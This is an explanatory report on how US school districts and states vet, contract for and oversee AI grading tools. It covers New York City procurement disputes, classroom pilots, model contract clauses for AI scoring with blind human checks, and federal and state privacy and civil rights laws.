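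Panel members had little information at the April 2026 meeting. The contract with Age of Learning, which makes software for young children, stated that it "contains no AI products", then described an optional feature that used AI to recommend lessons from students' assessments. A company representative told the panel that teachers could turn the software off at any time, but the panel rejected the contract. At the same meeting it approved one with Kaplan, which had recently added AI to its test preparation and had suffered a data breach affecting 1.4 million people, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*.

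The members may have had good reasons for treating the two differently, such as the age of the children. But Greg Faulkner, who chaired the panel, said members had received no briefings on AI research and he didn't know enough about the technology. More than 100 people spoke at the meeting, most against any AI in classrooms. Without briefings, members had to rely on those speakers, the vendors and the department that wanted the contracts approved.

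### Trying a tool first

Sumner County's approach gives decision-makers evidence beyond documents. Five days in one classroom can show whether students can follow the tool and whether its comments make sense, but not whether students' reading improves. The second stage, in half of the district's sixth-grade classrooms, could begin to show that by allowing a comparison with the other half. The comparison is fair only if the district doesn't let the most enthusiastic teachers volunteer. A district can also drop a tool after five days at almost no cost, which is much harder once it has signed a three-year contract.

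Trials can reveal faults that a privacy review isn't designed to find. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school teacher who piloted an AI tool and noticed it penalizing or misreading English learners. This is one secondhand story, and a single teacher would notice only a large gap. A pilot across half a grade would have a better chance of finding smaller gaps if people also graded some of the work.

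Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California, who used to develop education technology, told CalMatters that evaluation has to continue after the purchase because different versions of a model can produce different results. A district could keep the student work from its pilot and run it through the tool again after each major update.

A careful approval process achieves little if teachers can use any tool they like, and Chicago addresses this by blocking unapproved AI products on its network. The block can't stop a teacher from grading with an unapproved tool on a home laptop. It also makes every delay in reviewing a useful product more harmful, because nobody can use the product at school in the meantime.

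### Renewal

By the time a contract comes up for renewal, a district has more evidence about the product than ever, but it may depend on the product too much to drop it. The Oracle extension, for example, supported a help center for more than 150,000 employees and an enrollment center that takes about 1,000 calls a day, on matters including student transportation and special education, according to *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval* (Zimmerman, 2026). After the panel rejected the extension in August 2026, officials warned that these "mission critical" systems could be disrupted just as the school year began.

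Officials said the contract included no AI tools, Chalkbeat reported at the time, but it still failed because of panel members' doubts about data privacy and AI spending. More members voted for it than against it, but it needed 13 votes in favor, so abstentions and absences had the same effect as votes against. The panel approved the extension a month later, some members reluctantly. Requiring a fixed number of votes in favor is a strong safeguard against hasty purchases, but it can also block a contract that schools rely on because too few members attend.

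In October 2026 the panel also extended a PowerSchool contract for a system that reports absent teachers. Haimson (2026) objected in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* because of the company's data breach. The breach involved a different PowerSchool product, but a district deciding whether to renew could reasonably ask what the company had changed since.

In July 2026, New York City schools chancellor Kamar Samuels asked principals to hold off on buying software until the city finished its AI policy. The pause also affected renewals. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) explains that schools often have to submit a new purchase order every year, even for programs they have long used. Samuels exempted software that schools needed for opening, but two weeks before classes began, principals told Chalkbeat they still couldn't renew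 their online gradebooks. A freeze limited to products that use AI would have done less damage, but the city could not easily have written one because it didn't know which products used AI.

### Who should do the checking

Gallagher told CalMatters that keeping up with AI products is "close to impossible" for districts and schools, especially small ones with no staff to spare. She wants state officials or trusted nonprofits to help judge which tools to trust. Having thousands of districts repeat the same review is wasteful, and a state can also make vendors answer questions when a small district can't.

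But if a state chooses a bad product, every district gets it. New Mexico required an AI reading assessment, made by Amira, that records children's voices. In August 2026, Education Week reported that the Los Alamos district was pausing its use of the assessment until concerns about security and accuracy were resolved. Santa Fe planned to switch to software that doesn't record voices unless the state gave it direction. A state list of tested products would spare districts most of the work of evaluating products without forcing them to use one they distrust.

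Administrators and vendors argue that delay can do harm too. One Manhattan principal told Chalkbeat during the software freeze that the school had already built its budget and planned extra help for students around programs it might not get. When the comptroller criticized the EPS reading tutor in 2024, an Education Department spokesperson answered that only selected students who struggled with reading used it. The best argument against a blanket pause is that a child who is behind in third grade can't wait three years for a study, but this assumes that the tutor works.

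Haimson wants independent security audits and peer-reviewed research showing that a product helps students before the city buys it. Mayor Zohran Mamdani took a similar position when he announced the moratorium, saying he had yet to see a study, apart from company-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). The randomized trial of AI feedback on middle schoolers' writing may be an exception, though a weak one.

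An independent audit is a reasonable condition for any tool that collects children's data. Requiring peer-reviewed proof for each product would rule out nearly everything, because the vendor would probably have replaced the model by the time a journal published the study. Districts can get useful evidence sooner by running trials like Sumner County's, having someone other than the vendor measure the results, and publishing them.

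New York could have done this with the reading tutor by comparing the progress of the 46,000 students using it with that of similar students in other schools. The department defended the tutor by saying schools had used it for years, and the vendor called it "a proven product". Faulkner told Chalkbeat in December 2024 that the city had not clearly shown the program worked in the schools that already had it.

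## What contracts and laws require of vendors and districts

A district has the most power over a vendor just before it signs a contract. Afterward, it is generally bound by the terms it accepted (Burch, Byon and colleagues, 2026). That University of Southern California study, *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights*, surveyed leaders of 27 large urban districts about how they buy AI. Over 80% said their AI contracts included at least four privacy and data protections, but only about half had begun to develop a procedure for checking algorithms for bias. The true shares may be lower, because when people from the same district gave conflicting answers, the researchers used the one most favorable to the district.

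Google's foundation paid for the study, which argues that some vendors charge high prices for what cheaper general-purpose AI tools can already do. Google sells Gemini to schools, so this argument serves its interests, though it may still be right. The survey results don't favor any company.

### Clauses that matter for scoring

*Artificial Intelligence and State Assessment Contracts* (Rupp, 2026) has the most detailed model contract language for AI scoring. Rupp, of the Center for Assessment, wrote the clauses for state tests, but a district could adapt many of them for a classroom grading tool. The clauses are a starting point for a lawyer and leave most of the numbers blank.

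| Issue | What Rupp's clauses require | What the buyer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before launch | Tests against agreed pass marks, with results by student group | The pass marks and the number of essays per group |
| Model changes | The state's written approval before any "foundational" change | Which changes count as foundational |
| Checks during use | Ongoing monitoring, with a summary at least once a year | How many answers people reread, and how often |
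| Error logs | Inputs, outputs and human decisions, on request | How quickly the vendor must supply them |
| Errors | A written report and a plan to fix the problem | Who pays |
| Student data | The state owns it, and the vendor deletes, returns or de-identifies it at the end | The deadline |
| Training on student work | None for general commercial products without permission | Whether other states may use the resulting scoring models |
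| Vendor failure | Backup plans for outside AI services that the vendor relies on | What happens if the vendor itself fails |

Pass marks for bias checks need to come with a minimum number of essays from each student group, because a biased scoring engine can easily pass a check that includes only a few dozen from each.

The clauses on model changes can conflict. Several require the state's approval before a major change, but another requires only notice within a set number of days of deploying a new or changed component, so the vendor could give notice after the change. Rupp says some clauses are variations on one another and tells states to look for conflicts. A state that copied both kinds of clause without checking for conflicts would give its vendor an argument that notice after the change was enough.

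A classroom vendor may not control when its model changes, because the company that supplies the model can retire it. The contract can still require the vendor to score a few hundred old essays, saved by the district, with both the old and new models and report the average difference before switching. This comparison would have revealed the jump in scores between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in Estonia.

Making the vendor pay for rescoring would be a small penalty. At the cost per answer implied by Texas's estimate, having people rescore the roughly 1,400 essays in the Massachusetts error would have cost less than $2,400. A credit to the state of $100 for each wrong score would have come to about $140,000, enough to justify more testing beforehand. Vendors would raise their prices to cover some of that risk. A large penalty could also tempt them to hide mistakes, so the contract could set a lower penalty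 for errors that the vendor finds and reports itself.

Contracts can't simply ban training on student answers, since a state's scoring engine has to be trained on them. Rupp's clauses let a vendor train models dedicated to assessment but not general commercial products. A vendor could read this as permission to offer models trained for one state to another state. Deleting the essays at the end of the contract doesn't remove what a model learned from them, so the contract should say who may keep using the model.

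The most serious gap concerns vendor failure, as AllHere's bankruptcy suggests. A promise to fix errors or refund money is worth little if the company has no staff or cash. The district has to protect itself before that happens, by paying only for features that work, receiving regular copies of scores and logs, and requiring the vendor to delete student data if it stops operating. A state with a test under way also needs the right to have another company run the engine until scoring ends.

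Burch and colleagues recommend a contract clause that lets a district turn off a product's AI features and keep using the rest. They also recommend barring vendors from activating new AI features in existing software until the district has reviewed them. Both terms would have helped New York City when it had to work out which of its approved products contained AI.

### Making "human oversight" testable

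A contract might say, "The vendor will ensure appropriate human oversight of AI scoring." A vendor could meet that promise by having one employee glance at a chart each morning. Rupp's wording is stronger because it requires documented human review and forbids high-stakes decisions based only on AI. But a reader could still satisfy it by looking at the engine's score and clicking "accept."

A clause that the state could test might read:

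> For each essay question, trained readers who cannot see the engine's scores will score a random 10% of answers, every answer of 50 words or more that the engine scored as zero, and at least 400 answers from each student group the state names. The human score will replace the engine's score. Each week, the vendor will give the state both scores for every answer a person read, using the scores that will appear on student reports. If exact agreement in the random sample falls more than five percentage points below the rate for two human readers, people will score that question until the state approves the engine again.

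The state can check each of these promises by counting rows in a file. The rule on zeros would probably have sent the Lowell essay that the engine scored 0 out of 7 to a person. The wording about student reports covers faults that occur after scoring, which may have caused the Massachusetts error.

The five-point trigger needs a large enough sample. If the engine truly matches human scorers 65% of the time, the rate measured on 200 essays will be within about 6.6 points of that 95% of the time, so the trigger would often go off by chance. With 1,000 essays, the margin is about 3 points. The contract could let the state combine several weeks of results to reach 1,000.

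A district could write a smaller version for a classroom tool. The software could hide its score on one essay in ten until the teacher had entered a grade, and the vendor could report how far apart the two were. Rupp suggests tracking how often people override the AI, but without a blind sample, a low override rate could mean either that the tool is excellent or that teachers aren't checking its scores.

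Families usually can't enforce these contracts because they are not parties to them. If the district or state ignores a breach, a parent has to rely on the law.

### Student records and children's data

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) limits what schools that receive federal money may disclose from student records without a parent's consent. Its exception for "school officials" can include a vendor, but only if the vendor does work that school employees would otherwise do, uses the records only for that work, and stays under the school's direct control in how it handles them. Most grading software relies on this exception. A teacher who pastes an essay with the student's name into a personal ChatGPT account is probably not covered, since the district has no agreement with the company.

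FERPA lets parents see their child's records and ask for corrections. That would help if someone recorded an essay's score of 6 as a 0, but not if the family thinks the essay deserved a higher score.

FERPA's main weakness is enforcement. In a California Legislature analysis, the legislator who wrote a new state privacy law argued that federal law regulates schools instead of education technology companies and gives families no way to enforce it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that individuals cannot sue under FERPA. They can complain to the US Department of Education, whose strongest penalty is to withhold federal money from the school. That would hurt the school's students even if the vendor made the mistake.

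The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies directly to companies and requires websites and apps to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Companies may no longer keep children's data indefinitely, although K-12 Dive notes that the rule sets no maximum period.

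The FTC's rule does not settle the issue schools most wanted settled, whether they can consent to educational products on parents' behalf. FTC guidance has long allowed this, and the agency had proposed adding it to the rule. FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) says the agency held back because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA that might conflict. The FTC says it will keep following its guidance, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025), but guidance is easier to change or challenge than a rule. Attorney Andrew Liddell told K-12 Dive that letting districts give this authorization would have been unprecedented.

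COPPA also does little to regulate grading. It covers information that companies collect online from children under 13, so it doesn't protect older students and probably doesn't apply when a teacher uploads a fifth grader's essay. The FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, but families cannot sue.

### Civil rights law after July 2026

A biased scoring engine would most likely harm students without anyone intending it, for example by learning from biased human scores. Lawyers call this kind of harm disparate impact.

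On July 24, 2026, the Department of Education removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs. Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026), in *Disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI eliminated*, write that the department's civil rights office will now pursue only intentional discrimination. A 2001 Supreme Court decision had already ended families' right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. If an engine scores one racial group too low by accident, neither families nor the department can now use Title VI to stop it. Intent is hard to prove because, under Supreme Court precedent, showing that officials knew a policy would hurt one group more is not enough.

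The U.S. Department of Education overstates how its old rules worked when it says that they let demographic data alone prove a violation and pushed schools to treat students by race. Catherine Lhamon, who led the department's civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, said in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules* (Walsh and Sawchuk, 2026) that the office sometimes investigated unequal discipline and found no unjustified impact. The department's legal argument is stronger. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court called it "beyond dispute" that Title VI covers only intentional discrimination, and assumed without deciding that rules against disparate impact were valid.

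The change may affect contracts even though the department rarely, if ever, investigated scoring software. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund told Walsh and Sawchuk that the rules influenced school policies even without strict enforcement. A state testing office that wanted scores broken down by race could point to the rules when a vendor objected to the cost. Now it has to rely on the contract. One of Rupp's clauses bars a vendor from using a system in high-stakes scoring if evidence shows serious, uncorrected gaps for protected groups, unless the state explicitly allows limited use with safeguards.

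A court could still restore the rules. Civil rights groups say the department should have asked for public comment first, and Mitropoulos and Hildonen think a legal challenge is likely. State civil rights laws also remain in force, and some may cover unintentional harm.

Disability law is stronger for families. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act require schools to make reasonable accommodations, and the July change to Title VI did not affect either law. If a scoring engine handles misspelled words badly, the family of a child with dyslexia could ask for a person to score the child's state essay. Families can complain to the Department of Education or sue. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which governs special education plans, they usually have to go through a hearing before they can sue.

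### State laws on AI and student data

States are passing AI laws for schools quickly, but few of the new laws address whether scores are accurate. The New Mexico Legislative Education Study Committee's *AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counted 24 states that had enacted AI education laws or resolutions since 2025. Many of the 2026 laws in FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) require courses about AI or require districts to write a policy.

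The *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), in effect since July 1, prohibits using AI as the "primary basis" for grading, discipline, placement or promotion. Each district must give parents a list of its AI tools every year, with the vendors, the student data they collect and the purpose of each tool.

The rest of the law will be harder to apply. It requires school staff to review AI outputs before anyone uses them for instruction, feedback or assessment. Read literally, that would bar any tool that gives students instant comments. The law leaves unclear whether a teacher who accepts an AI score after a ten-second look has made AI the primary basis for the grade. Parents can opt their children out of AI that students use directly, but not out of a grading tool that only the teacher uses. The law sets no penalty and gives families no right to sue.

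California's AB 1159, which the governor signed on September 10, 2026, bars education technology companies from using students' identifiable information to train generative AI or develop AI systems. It protects student data but does not cover grades. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026) says the state's existing privacy laws for younger students had produced one public enforcement action in a decade. When the new law takes effect in January 2027, students actually harmed by a violation will be able to sue the company.

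The law's text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), has exceptions that affect grading. Companies may still use student information to maintain or improve their own product, and may use de-identified work to improve educational products. A vendor could therefore argue that it may refine its essay grader on student essays. The ban on developing AI systems suggests otherwise, and a court may have to decide. The law also excludes general-audience services that their makers did not design or market for schools, so it may not protect a student whose teacher uses an ordinary chatbot account.

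| Law | Who can enforce it | Can a family sue? |
|---|---|---|
| FERPA | US Department of Education | No |
| COPPA | FTC and state attorneys general | No |
| Title VI, intentional discrimination | US Department of Education and courts | Yes |
| Title VI, unintentional harm | Nobody, since July 2026 | No, since 2001 |
| Section 504 and the Americans with Disabilities Act | Federal agencies and courts | Yes |
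| Oklahoma's AI law | The law names no one | It creates no right to |
| California's AB 1159 | The state and harmed students | Yes, from January 2027, but only the company |

None of these laws gives a student a general right to an accurate score.

### Guidance without enforcement

In a July 2025 letter, the US Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI for purposes such as tutoring and instructional materials, as long as they followed the law and kept educators in charge. The letter included no accuracy standard or testing method for grading tools. The omission may be deliberate, since federal law restricts the department's control over curriculum. The department could still publish test results for widely used products without telling anyone what to buy.

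Pennsylvania's advice is more practical. According to Sequeira, it tells schools to find out who controls the data they enter, limit what they share, check whether a tool improves student performance, and keep a person "in the loop" for grading and discipline. Like a vague contract clause, the last instruction doesn't say what the person must do.

In 2025, the Southern Regional Education Board, which advises 16 states, published a checklist for buying and evaluating AI. Leslie Eaves, who co-led the board's AI commission, told Sequeira that adults should test a tool before students use it. Teachers could test a grading tool in an afternoon by grading 30 old essays themselves and comparing their grades with the software's.

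California districts can use a shared data privacy agreement, a contract that limits what a vendor may do with student data. Vendors sign the standard terms, and districts can search a database of signers. A small district gets terms that it might not have won alone. The agreement covers privacy but not whether the vendor's scores are accurate or fair. Districts could write a similar standard addendum for scoring that requires results by student group, notice of model changes and a blind human check.

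In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes statewide rules for buying AI. It also wants states to monitor tools after purchase, respond to failures, help districts with technical questions, hold vendors accountable and train superintendents. The federation argues that states and the Department of Education already have the power to do this. Most districts would welcome the technical help, but states would have to pay for it, and rules without funding would add paperwork for small districts.

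### One state standard or local choice

Vendors know more about their products than districts do, as Mark Schneider of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, told Sequeira. He asked for ways to help districts choose better. Burch and colleagues found that districts serving mostly students of color spend more per student on AI than majority-White ones, and they argue that the districts most exposed to these tools often have the fewest staff to evaluate them. A state can hire two specialists to question a vendor on behalf of several hundred districts.

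Supporters of California's law make a similar case for privacy. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student* says one statewide minimum would spare schools from negotiating the same data terms with each vendor. Vendors would also benefit, because one set of terms is cheaper to meet than hundreds.

The case for local choice is that districts have different students and needs, and that a state can pick a bad product for everyone or issue mandates without funding them. Oklahoma's law includes a provision meant to address these concerns, which states that the law doesn't limit school boards' authority over instruction or technology.

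Districts often buy AI with little local input, and a decision made by a few central-office administrators doesn't draw on much local knowledge. In 65% of the districts that Burch and colleagues surveyed, teachers had little or no part in buying AI, and fewer than four in ten districts had a formal way for teachers, students or families to comment on its effects.

The two sides disagree less if the standard covers only questions that have the same answer in every district. A state can decide once whether vendors may train on student work, must disclose model changes, or must report results by group. Each district needs its own trial to find out whether a tool matches its teachers' grading and is worth the money. Districts could still ask for more than the state minimum or buy nothing.

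The state agency that would write the rules for scoring software also signs the contract for the state test, so it may not want to set a standard that its own vendor would fail. An independent auditor, or a legal duty to publish how closely the software's scores match human scores for each student group, would help more than another layer of state approval.

Maryland's 2026 law requires districts to adopt AI policies that follow state guidance and to buy AI tools according to state requirements. The House version of the bill gives districts 120 days from the release of the guidance to adopt a policy, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Conduit Street's *Deadline for AI Policies in Local Schools Approaches in Maryland* (2026) reported in September that it was unclear whether the statewide advisory group created by the law had met.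 The group's first report is not due until December 2027, and districts that buy grading tools before then will have to write many of their own contract clauses.
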